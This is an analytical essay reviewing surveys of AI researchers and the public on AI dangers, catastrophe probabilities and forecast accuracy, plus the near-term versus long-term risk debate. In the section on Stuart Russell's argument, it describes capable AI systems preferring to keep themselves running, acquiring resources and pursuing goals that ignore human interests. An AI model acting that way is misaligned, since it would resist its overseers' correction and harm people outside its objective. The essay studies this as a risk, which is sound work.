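Men rated the issues 0.28 points lower than women and people of other genders did, after Zhang and colleagues controlled for the issue, the country and the kind of workplace. That difference is larger than the gap between the ratings for criminal justice and value alignment. If half the respondents had been men, instead of nine in ten, the average rating would have been roughly 0.1 points higher. The ranking would have stayed much the same unless women were especially worried about particular issues, and the survey included too few women to find out.

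Where researchers took their first degree also seems to have mattered. Graduates of European universities gave surveillance an average rating of 2.81, their highest for any item. Graduates of North American universities gave it 2.52 and those of Asian universities 2.39. The 27 people with Chinese degrees who rated it gave it an average of 2.10. Graduates of US universities rated criminal justice highest, at 2.69, perhaps because American courts were already using criminal justice software that ProPublica had made notorious.

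US-China competition followed a different pattern. Graduates of Chinese universities rated it at 2.26, US graduates at 1.90 and European graduates at 1.59. Concern was thus highest among those who had studied in the two rival countries. However, only 17 graduates of Chinese universities rated this item, and the difference between them and the US graduates could be due to chance.

Researchers in industry gave data privacy a higher rating than academics did (2.71 against 2.50), even though many technology companies make money from personal data. This may be because people who work with such data know more about how companies use it. But with 13 issues to compare, one difference of this size could also have arisen by chance, and industry researchers did not give higher ratings overall.

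### A ranking of crimes by experts at a workshop

Researchers at University College London used a method that avoided the crowding at the top of the scale. Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues (2020), in *AI-Enabled Future Crime*, collected ideas for crimes from academic papers, news reports and fiction. They then brought together 31 people from universities, companies, the police and government for a two-day workshop. The participants considered 20 crimes that AI might make possible or easier over the next 15 years and sorted them relative to one another. They did this on four points:

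- Harm: how badly the crime would hurt its victims or society.
- Profit: how much the criminal would gain, in money or in some other way.
- Achievability: how easily criminals could carry it out.
- Defeat: how hard it would be to prevent or stop.

Participants who wanted to move one crime up had to move another down, so they couldn't call everything very important. They also judged harm and achievability separately, whereas the 2019 survey had combined the two. However, a relative ranking doesn't show the absolute size of a danger, so the crime at the top might be a serious threat or merely the worst of 20 minor ones.

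| Level of concern | Examples |
|---|---|
| High | Imitating people in audio or video, driverless vehicles as weapons, tailored phishing, disrupting systems that AI controls, large-scale blackmail, fake news written by AI |
| Medium | Misuse of military robots, attacks by autonomous drones, tricking face recognition |
| Low | Burglar robots, AI-assisted stalking, forged art or music, fake reviews |

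The participants ranked imitation first because it would be difficult to detect and could serve many purposes, from ruining a politician to tricking parents with a video call from their "child". They put burglar robots, small machines that could get into a house through a letterbox or cat flap, near the bottom because a cage behind the letterbox would stop them.

This ranking has been partly right so far. Criminals have used cloned voices and faces to commit fraud, which supports ranking imitation high. But nobody is known to have used a driverless vehicle as a weapon, perhaps because a criminal can drive a car himself.

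Security experts and machine learning researchers answered different questions, so their answers don't show that the security experts feared deepfakes more. Caldwell and colleagues asked only about crime, so their ranking left out mass unemployment, government surveillance and accidents. The 2019 respondents judged how important it was to manage online manipulation, not how much a criminal could gain by it.

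### Newer rankings by AI researchers

In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. They described several scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next 30 years: none, a little, substantial or extreme. These were the five with the most support:

| Scenario | Share who thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern |
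|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI manipulates large-scale trends in public opinion | 79% |
| AI helps dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their people | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

False information had been in the middle of the 2019 list. By 2023 anyone could produce fluent text and realistic pictures with a cheap or free program, so researchers may have become more worried about it. But Grace and colleagues also asked a different question, covered a longer period and used a different list. Their scenario about bias used discrimination in hiring as its example, a kind of bias that researchers had considered less important in 2019. That scenario did not reach the top five, and nobody knows how one about bias in criminal courts would have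 ranked.

The 2023 list also included a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly chosen goals, so researchers who feared this could say so. It too finished outside the top five. As in 2019, researchers could express concern about every scenario without having to choose between them, and more than 30% expressed substantial or extreme concern about even the scenario that worried them least overall.

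O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed an even larger group of 4,260 AI researchers for *Visions, Values, Voices* (2025). Disinformation was again the most common concern, at 77%, followed by the use of people's data without consent at 65% and cybercrime at 59%. Grace and colleagues worded their questions differently, so the two surveys' agreement on false information is good evidence that the worry is widespread. All three concerns had counterparts on the 2019 list.

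### Pew's comparison of experts and the public

The Pew Research Center compared experts with the American public more directly in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Between August and October 2024, it surveyed 1,013 people in the United States who had presented or written papers for AI conferences. It asked 5,410 US adults the same questions in August 2024. The table shows what share of each group was extremely or very concerned about each problem.

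| Concern | AI experts | US public |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| AI being used to impersonate people | 65% | 78% |
| Misuse of personal information | 60% | 71% |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Less connection between people | 37% | 57% |
| Job losses | 25% | 56% |

These experts' leading concern was inaccurate information, but in a different sense from the one in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. Pew's wording covers a chatbot that mistakenly gives someone the wrong dose of a medicine. Grace and colleagues gave the example of deepfakes, which people usually make on purpose. Making chatbots more accurate could reduce such mistakes but would do little about deepfakes.

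As in 2019, experts were much less worried than the public about jobs. The gap appears in two surveys with different wording, so it is probably real. It is less clear which group judges the risk better. The experts' own skills have been in high demand, and a clerk who fears losing her job may know more than they do about which of her tasks a program could take over.

Pew also found that 63% of male experts but only 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Surveys of AI researchers still reach far more men than women, so their overall results are probably more optimistic than they would be if men and women were equally represented.

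## How likely did researchers think a catastrophe was?

In the 2016 survey, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, if machines ever became better than people at every task. In the 2019 survey, the median was 2%. A minority gave much higher numbers, which raised the averages. A later round, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, included a direct question about extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 10%. These answers are good evidence that many researchers took the danger seriously, but much weaker evidence of how large it is, because they depended on the wording of the questions and the same researchers misjudged some kinds of progress by decades.

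### Müller and Bostrom's poll

The philosophers Müller and Bostrom had asked a similar question in an earlier poll of four groups, run between November 2012 and May 2013 and published in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They defined HLMI as a machine that could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a lower standard than in the later surveys. They asked respondents to assume that such a machine would one day exist and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad, which the form labeled an "existential catastrophe".

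| Group | Replies | On balance bad (mean) | Extremely bad (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 12% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 | 13% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 13% | 8% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 13% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom added the probabilities of the two bad outcomes and reported that experts saw about a one in three chance that superintelligence would turn out badly. The question mentioned only HLMI, but the previous one was about how soon far more capable machines would follow (the median respondent put the chance of this at 75% within 30 years), so respondents may well have had superintelligence in mind.

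The result depended heavily on who answered. About two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted. Among the other 55 replies, from the Greek association and the most-cited authors, the average probability of an extremely bad outcome was only about 7%.

People who thought the subject was nonsense may also have stayed away. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom wrote personally to 28 people who had not replied, to find out whether they agreed with him. Three then answered, and all three expected HLMI earlier than their group's average. This is some evidence that skeptics were not more likely to stay away, but three replies are too few to represent the hundreds of people who didn't respond.

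Researchers had disagreed about this danger long before modern machine learning. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that Donald Michie reported in 1973. About half of those who answered a question about machines taking over human affairs called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

### The answers from 2016 and 2019

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked machine learning researchers almost the same question in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They defined HLMI as doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and they replaced "existential catastrophe" with "e.g., human extinction". The 2019 survey repeated the question, and 373 people answered it.

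| Long-run outcome of HLMI | Median, 2016 | Median, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 20% |
| On balance good | 25% | 27% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 16% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 2% |
| Total | 80% | 75% |

Each respondent's answers had to add up to 100%, but the medians don't. A median is the middle answer when all the answers to one item are put in order, and a different person may be in the middle for each item. Three invented respondents show how this works:

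| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 60% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| On balance good | 30% | 45% | 15% | 30% | 30% |
| More or less neutral | 10% | 20% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| On balance bad | 0% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad | 0% | 5% | 40% | 5% | 15% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Ben's answer of 5% for an extremely bad outcome is the middle one, so it is the median. The mean is 15% because Chloe's answer of 40% raises it. If Chloe had answered 70%, the mean would be 25% and the median would still be 5%.

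The real answers in 2019 were skewed in the same way, with a mean of 7% for an extremely bad outcome and a median of 2%. At the optimistic extreme, 11% of respondents gave the two good outcomes a combined probability of 100%. Müller and Bostrom published means, so their 18% should be compared with the 7% mean, not the 2% median.

A median of 5% means that at least half the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more, but it is easy to misread as "5% of researchers expect extinction". *Forecasting AI Progress*, the paper on the 2019 forecasts, makes a similar slip when it describes its own median of 2% as "2% noting it could lead to human extinction".

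The figures are also conditional, because respondents had to assume that HLMI would exist. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 40% chance of ever arriving, and a 10% chance of leading to a terrible outcome if it does, would answer 10%, even though they put the overall risk at 4%.

The drop from 5% to 2% doesn't prove that researchers had become less worried. Most 2019 respondents read a definition of HLMI that was easier to meet, under which machines had to outperform the typical paid worker at over 90% of economically relevant tasks. A machine that falls short of people at some tasks may seem less dangerous. AI Impacts warns in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that the 2019 survey changed the wording of many questions, including how they defined HLMI.

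*Forecasting AI Progress* found no significant change in the respondents' overall outlook between 2016 and 2019. It scores the outcomes from -2 (extremely bad) to 2 (extremely good) and weights each score by the outcome's probability, which gives mildly optimistic averages of 0.52 for 2016 and 0.59 for 2019. These averages don't show how likely respondents thought the extreme outcomes were. Someone who saw a 50% chance of an extremely good outcome and a 50% chance of extinction would score 0, the same as someone who was certain that little would change.

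### The dispute over Etzioni's poll

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, published an article in MIT Technology Review called *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity*. He thought Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had relied too much on Bostrom's poll with Müller, so he ran his own. He wrote to 193 senior researchers whom the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had honoured as fellows, and 80 replied.

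Etzioni gave the fellows Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when they thought it would be achieved. Nobody chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni combined the last two groups and concluded that 92.5% of the fellows considered superintelligence too far off to foresee.

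Allan Dafoe, one of Grace's co-authors on the 2016 survey, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that November with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Müller and Bostrom had asked about danger, and more than half of their respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15% or more. Dafoe and Russell added that Bostrom's argument had never depended on superintelligence arriving soon.

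Critics of the headline were right, because Etzioni's poll could not show that experts saw no threat. A fellow who expected superintelligence in 40 years and feared it would kill everyone had to choose the same answer, "more than 25 years", as one who expected it in 400 years and looked forward to it. Geoffrey Hinton, who let Etzioni name him as a respondent, had signed the 2015 open letter on AI research priorities. In 2023 he left Google and began warning publicly about the danger.

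However, the conditional question did not account for the possibility that superintelligence would never come. Etzioni found that a quarter of the senior researchers he polled thought it never would, so for them the risk of dying from it was zero. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, only 4% answered "never" when asked by what year there would be a 50% chance of HLMI. HLMI is a lower standard than superintelligence, which explains some of the gap, but the two polls also reached different kinds of people.

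### How the wording changed the dates

The surveys also included questions about when HLMI would arrive, because people have much longer to make it safe if it is centuries away. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's three estimates, showing the probability of HLMI rising over time, and then averaged the curves. In the 2016 survey, the average probability of HLMI arriving was 10% within nine years and 50% within 45 years.

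The 2019 survey gave almost the same date, 2060. Its organisers also resurveyed the people who had answered in 2016. For the 49 whose answers they could match, the combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people this could have been chance.

Both surveys worded the question in two ways. Some respondents estimated how likely HLMI was within a given number of years (10, 20 and 40 in the 2016 survey). Others estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The people who were given probabilities gave earlier dates, even though either form can express the same belief, such as an even chance of HLMI within 40 years.

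In 2019, with other characteristics held constant, their dates were about 43% closer. (*Forecasting AI Progress* gives 57%, which is a difference of 0.57 in natural logarithms misread as a percentage.) Grace and colleagues found a framing effect in all their prediction questions. Nobody knew which form produced better forecasts, so they averaged the two.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks had a much larger effect. Some respondents in the 2016 survey forecast the full automation of labour, when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their average forecast reached 50% after 122 years, compared with 45 years for HLMI. An occupation consists of tasks, so it is hard to see why machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people would need another 77 years to do every occupation.

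Taken together, the field's forecasts for HLMI and for the job of AI researcher were strangely inconsistent. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years but did not expect the job of AI researcher to be automatable for 109 years. For those who had studied in North America, the figures were 74 and 124 years. Different people answered the two questions, so individual respondents may not have contradicted themselves.

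Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, suggested in *AI Impacts Survey* that respondents might expect people to bar machines from at least one job. Some may have, but the definition covers machines that *could* be built, even if people wouldn't let them work. The word "occupation" may also have made respondents think of the hardest jobs, and "task" of something small and easy to specify. Whatever the reason, someone who read only one of the two answers would have a very different idea of how much time there was to prepare from someone who read only the other.

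### Testing the forecasts against events

Nobody can yet check forecasts of what HLMI would do to humanity, but the 2016 respondents also forecast 32 smaller milestones, and enough time has passed to judge some of them. Grace and colleagues counted a milestone as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to, so a milestone may have been feasible some time before anyone demonstrated it.

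| Milestone | Even chance by (2016 forecast) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 2019 | Not met by June 2022 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | 2022 | Late: robots could fold laundry by 2025, but slowly |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Agent57 did so in 2020 |
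| Write a high-school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | Language models could do this by about 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | DeepSeek reported a higher score than any student's in 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2059 | Possibly met, or close to it, in 2026 |

At first the respondents seemed slightly too optimistic about progress. According to *Forecasting AI Progress*, their answers implied that about four milestones would be reached by January 2022, but only two were. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance, and nothing in the results at that point suggested that researchers were underestimating AI.

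AI's progress in mathematics has since changed that picture. In 2016 the 31 people who considered the last milestone in the table thought it was 43 years away. The 2019 respondents put the date about 12 years earlier. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a collection of mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that many came with proofs that a computer can check, and that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the rest. An essay published that month was titled *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

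It is too early to say that the milestone has been met in full. The system has to think of the theorems as well as prove them, routinely and autonomously, and mathematicians need time to judge whether so many results are correct and interesting enough for a top journal. But even if the milestone takes several more years to meet, the 2016 forecast will have been wrong by about three decades.

The respondents were too pessimistic about mathematics and writing and too optimistic about folding laundry. They may have ranked tasks by how hard people find them. Folding a shirt is easy for a person, but a robot has to handle soft cloth that lies differently each time.

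How accurate the forecasts appear also depends partly on how researchers combine the answers. With the original method, the 2016 answers on Atari games give an even chance by 2025. *Forecasting AI Progress* applied a newer method to the same answers and got late 2033. Agent57 arrived five years before the first date and more than thirteen years before the second.

This record is a reason to think that HLMI may come sooner than the 2016 respondents expected, but it doesn't justify changing their 5% estimate, since people can misjudge the speed of progress and still be right about its dangers. Nor can we use it to tell whose HLMI forecasts to trust, because people in the 2019 survey who expected the milestones early were not significantly more likely to expect HLMI early.

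### The later rounds

AI Impacts, the research project led by Katja Grace, has repeated the 2016 survey three times with nearly identical questions. On the five-outcome question, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was again 5% in both 2022 and 2023, but respondents disagreed widely. In 2022, a quarter of them gave such an outcome no chance, and 48% gave it at least a 10% chance.

Many respondents were both hopeful and worried. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 round, reports that 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of that group, 48% still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

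From 2022 the survey also included a more direct question, about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Respondents didn't have to assume that HLMI would arrive. The results of the fourth round appeared in September 2026 as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the main figures.

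| Fielded | Respondents | HLMI (50% chance) | Full automation (50% chance) | Extinction or disempowerment (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | Not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

The forecast date for HLMI moved 12 years closer between 2022 and 2023, the period in which ChatGPT appeared. In the latest round, it was still 56 years earlier than the date for full automation, so the contradiction seen in 2016 has shrunk but remains.

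The median risk estimate doubled between 2023 and 2024, but opinion probably changed less than that suggests. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question in the 2024 round, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. If two in every hundred respondents had answered 5% instead, the median would have dropped below 10%.

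One of those three versions was narrower than the others, covering only extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. That is one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet in 2023 the median for the narrow version was 10%, twice as high as for the general one. Perhaps naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine. Framing can therefore affect answers about outcomes as well as answers about dates.

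The latest round also appeared 21 months after the researchers answered it, so it can't show whether the events of 2025 and 2026 made them more afraid. Portfolio adds that the survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents.

### Criticism and replies

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, Grace responded to critics who complained that only a handful of people had answered the questions about extinction. She explained that the survey software had randomly assigned respondents to different versions, so each version had fewer answers, but at least 95% of all respondents had answered one of them. Very few people dropped out when they reached these questions. Her reply is convincing because random assignment kept the groups comparable, as in the 2019 survey.

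It is harder to tell whether the researchers who never started the survey would have answered differently. About 15% of those contacted took part in 2023, and about 10% in 2024. Grace replied that such rates are normal for very large surveys, but that doesn't rule out a biased sample.

Her better argument was about who responded. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and AI Impacts offered a $50 payment, which gave people a reason to take part even if they had no interest in the risks. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment was also 5% among those who had thought about the subject little or very little, so an excess of people already worried about AI can't explain that figure.

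However, if people who have hardly considered the question give the same answer as everyone else, their 5% may be more a polite guess than a judgement. AI Impacts found that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, which suggests that more thought would not remove the worry. But people who are already worried may be more likely to choose to think about it.

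Self-selection can strongly affect a survey's results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that put an adapted version of AI Impacts' question to people who had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject. Before the event, their average estimate was 50.5%, three times the researchers' average in 2023, although the wording and date of the surveys also differed. Nothing in AI Impacts' results suggests that people like these dominated its survey.

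The sample may also lean the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists the possibility that such surveys include too many researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. These researchers might expect HLMI to arrive early and to go well. Researchers who had studied in Asia were also less likely to respond in 2023, and those who did respond saw more risk than average. Respondents in a balanced sample might therefore have been slightly more worried.

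Other critics doubted that people who answered "5%" meant it literally. Most people rarely use very small probabilities, and someone who thinks a disaster is almost impossible may write a small whole-number percentage. In 2023 Karger and colleagues asked a group of people to give the risk as "1 in X", with examples such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The answers were nearly a million times lower than with the usual wording.

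AI Impacts replied that a person who meant one in a million would have written 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that this effect wouldn't explain the many respondents who gave 10%, 25% or 50%. Grace added that, as far as she knew, only one study had found the effect. The reply is persuasive about the high answers but less so about the low ones, because a result that changes a million-fold with the form of the question suggests that some people had no definite number in mind.

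A broader objection is that nobody has a sound method for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. Grace largely accepted this and said that people should treat the forecasts as rough guesses. But she defended the survey because its answers disproved many people's claim that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction. She also argued that governments have to guess at a technology's dangers when they decide whether to speed it up or slow it down, whether they admit it or not.

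She also conceded that she didn't know exactly what respondents were afraid of. "Extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" gives extinction only as an example, and "permanent and severe disempowerment" could include a worldwide dictatorship that used AI to stay in power forever. In their written comments, some respondents described disasters that would leave most people alive. Newspapers that report the results as the chance of human extinction therefore probably overstate how many researchers expect everyone to die.

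## How were present dangers weighed against long-term catastrophe?

In 2016 most machine learning researchers thought that advanced AI raised an important problem, but most also thought it was less valuable to work on at the time than other problems. Critics claimed that talk of catastrophe distracted people from harms AI was already doing. Researchers who tested this claim in 2025 found no such distraction among ordinary people, though their experiments could not show how politicians and funders divide their attention. Other scholars thought the division between near-term and long-term concerns was itself confused, and the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are hard to classify as either.

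### Stuart Russell's argument

In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues showed some respondents a short argument from Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, a contribution to a debate on the website Edge. Russell was not worried about machines becoming conscious. He was worried about machines that make very good decisions, in the sense of choosing whatever action best serves the goal their designers gave them. He saw two problems:

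1. The goal may not match human values, which are very difficult to pin down.
2. Any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep itself running and to acquire resources, because both help it complete its task.

He added a point from mathematics. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables, but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose a program runs a farm, and its only objective is the grain harvest, *y*. It can take up to 100 units of water, *w*, from a river, and each unit adds a tonne of grain:

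*y* = 50 + *w*, where 0 ≤ *w* ≤ 100

The program takes all 100 units of water and harvests 150 tonnes. A town downstream needs 40 units, but the town is not part of the objective. Leaving enough water for the town would reduce the harvest to 110 tonnes, which most people would gladly accept. Once the designers notice the mistake, they can limit the program to 60 units, but they may also have forgotten about fertiliser running into the river, or the neighbours' land. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

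### Important, but less valuable to work on

Grace and colleagues asked whether the argument pointed at an important problem, and how valuable it was to work on that problem today.

| Is it an important problem? | Share | Value of work on it today, compared with other AI problems | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% | Much less valuable | 22% |
| Not important | 19% | Less valuable | 41% |
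| Moderately important | 31% | As valuable | 28% |
| Very important | 34% | More valuable | 7% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | Much more valuable | 1% |

Seventy percent of respondents thought the problem was at least moderately important, and 63% thought working on it was less valuable than working on other problems. If the same people answered both questions, at least 33% held both views.

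The views are compatible because a problem can be important without being urgent. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander pointed out on his blog, Slate Star Codex, that people often confuse the two, although someone can expect advanced AI soon and think it safe, or expect it late and want to start preparing now. Russell held the second view. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* quotes him saying that he answered "more than 25 years" in Oren Etzioni's poll about when superintelligence would arrive.

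Respondents may also have seen little reason to start on Russell's problem decades early, because they expected plenty of warning and didn't think the problem was unusually hard. Grace and colleagues described an argument that once AI systems did nearly all research, they could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Only 29% thought this argument was likely to be broadly correct, and half thought it was unlikely to be. A third thought Russell's problem was harder than other problems in AI, and about a quarter thought it was easier.

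In their reply to Etzioni, Dafoe and Russell argued for starting anyway. They thought it would be dangerous to release a system more intelligent than the people who chose its goals, because the results would be unpredictable and perhaps irreversible. Waiting for more evidence is a bad policy if that evidence would be an irreversible mistake. They added that Norbert Wiener had stated the problem in 1960 and that researchers still hadn't solved it. But the lack of a solution could also support the majority's view, since it may be hard to make progress on a machine that doesn't exist.

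Many researchers thought the public worried for the wrong reasons, and their usual complaint was that it exaggerated AI's abilities. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), 74 respondents described what they saw as the most important misunderstandings behind people's fears. Thirteen wrote that people underestimated how far away human-level AI was, and 11 that people wrongly expected AI to control or fight humans. Hardly anyone complained that the public was neglecting some other danger, and only two wrote that people underestimated the risks to society as a whole.

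In the 2023 round of AI Impacts' survey, 54% of respondents called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, up from 39% in 2016. They still didn't generally think that working on it was more valuable than working on other problems.

### Did support for safety research grow?

In 2016, 47% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and 11% wanted a lower one. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found that 68% wanted a higher priority, but they had changed the definition of AI safety research after consulting safety researchers.

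| | 2016 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI safety research | Research aimed mainly at minimising the potential risks of AI, rather than at improving its capabilities | Research on making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend |
| Examples | Making algorithms understandable for the sake of safety; long-term existential risks; formal verification of AI; policies to maximise public benefit | Making algorithms understandable; coping with unfamiliar or hostile inputs; following the operator's true intentions |
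| Who should give it priority | Society | Industry, universities and governments, for instance |

The 2016 definition contrasted safety with capabilities, so a researcher might have feared that more safety meant less capability. It also mentioned existential risks, which some researchers thought far-fetched. The 2019 definition mentioned neither capabilities nor existential risks. It described qualities that almost any engineer would want, and a researcher who cared only about self-driving cars could support all of its examples. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that the different definitions might explain the increase.

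The 2019 figure of 68% is good evidence that most respondents wanted more work on reliable systems, but the rise from 47% does not show growing concern about a catastrophe. Respondents could want this work and still think a catastrophe unlikely, and the median respondent in that survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at only 2%.

Some of the increase was probably real. In its 2022 round, AI Impacts returned to a definition close to the 2016 one, and 69% of respondents wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Respondents to both questions were also comparing the ideal priority with the current one. Safety research grew between 2016 and 2019, so even an unchanged percentage would have meant that researchers wanted more of it in absolute terms.

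### How the public ranked AI among global risks

Americans in the 2018 public survey rated AI among the less likely and less damaging of 15 global risks. Each was an event that could significantly harm at least a tenth of the world's population. The table shows some of their ratings for the next ten years, from Zhang and Dafoe's report.

| Risk | Put the chance at 60% or more | Called the impact severe or catastrophic |
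|---|---|---|
| Harmful consequences of AI | 28% | 35% |
| Harmful consequences of synthetic biology | 26% | 37% |
| Use of weapons of mass destruction | 33% | 69% |
| Failure to address climate change | 45% | 43% |
| Major natural disasters | 63% | 64% |

Zhang and Dafoe offered two explanations for AI's low position. The average American may not have seen AI as a substantial global risk, or people may have worried about advanced AI but expected the harm to be more than ten years away. In support of the second explanation, 12% of respondents thought HLMI would be extremely bad for humanity, possibly causing human extinction, and another 22% thought it would be bad on balance.

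But respondents also expected HLMI soon, and the median respondent gave it a 54% chance of arriving by 2028. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause harm on a global scale works out at about 44%. If they thought only HLMI could do that much harm, they must have put the chance of it doing so once it arrived at about 0.44 ÷ 0.54, or roughly 80%. That is hard to reconcile with only a third of them expecting a bad outcome.

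People probably did not mean their percentages literally, since their answers implied that about eight of the 15 disasters would happen within ten years. The order of the risks is more believable than the percentages, and it suggests that in 2018 worries about AI were not replacing worries about war or the weather.

### The claim that catastrophe is a distraction

An early version of the distraction claim comes from the same debate as Russell's argument. In *The Myth Of AI*, a 2014 Edge talk, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier imagined cheap, 3-D-printed drones that could kill people. The drones might be launched by terrorists, disaffected teenagers or an AI. Lanier thought it mattered little which, because the drones do the killing and society would have to control them in any case. He called the focus on autonomous software "a massive misdirection" that let people in technology avoid a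 difficult political problem.

He also thought the myth of an independent machine hid the people behind it, and that if everyone talked about what the AI could do, nobody would ask who was owed money. Translation programs learned from examples by millions of human translators, and needed new examples every day as slang and current events changed. The translators were not paid for these examples, and their income and prospects were getting worse.

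Lanier was right that controlling dangerous equipment helps against any attacker, but who the attacker is can matter a great deal. Police can arrest a teenager, and fear of prison deters many others. Software can copy itself and try thousands of methods at once, so if it can't get drones, it may find another way to do harm. Lanier's argument works best if AI is no better than people at finding such alternatives, which he could reasonably assume in 2014.

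Kate Crawford, who later co-founded the AI Now Institute, wrote in a 2016 *New York Times* essay that the loudest voices on superintelligence belonged to affluent white men, for whom a superior machine might be the biggest threat. Meanwhile, she wrote, ordinary software was harming people who already faced discrimination. This difference in circumstances may explain why people focused on different dangers, but it can't show that the danger from superintelligence is unreal, since rich people would also die in a catastrophe.

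The dispute sharpened in 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In June the journal *Nature* replied with an editorial called *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editors worried that the image of an all-powerful machine encouraged countries to race to build one and let company executives dominate discussion of regulation. That November the UK government held a summit on the safety of the most advanced AI. Over 100 organisations and individuals complained in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by the technology.

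### The reply that both need the same work

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, tried to reconcile the two sides, which he called "presentists" and "futurists", in *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence* (2018). He thought the more important division was between researchers who build AI because it is intellectually interesting and those who want it to benefit society. If more researchers cared about the effects of their work, he argued, both present and future systems would be safer.

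Baum suggested three things that both sides could support: encouraging that attitude among researchers, technical work that makes any AI more beneficial, and policies that apply to all AI. For example, methods for explaining a program's decisions could help people see why it rejects women's job applications, and might one day help them see that a more capable system is pursuing the wrong goal. Regulators who learn to investigate self-driving car crashes will be better prepared for worse accidents.

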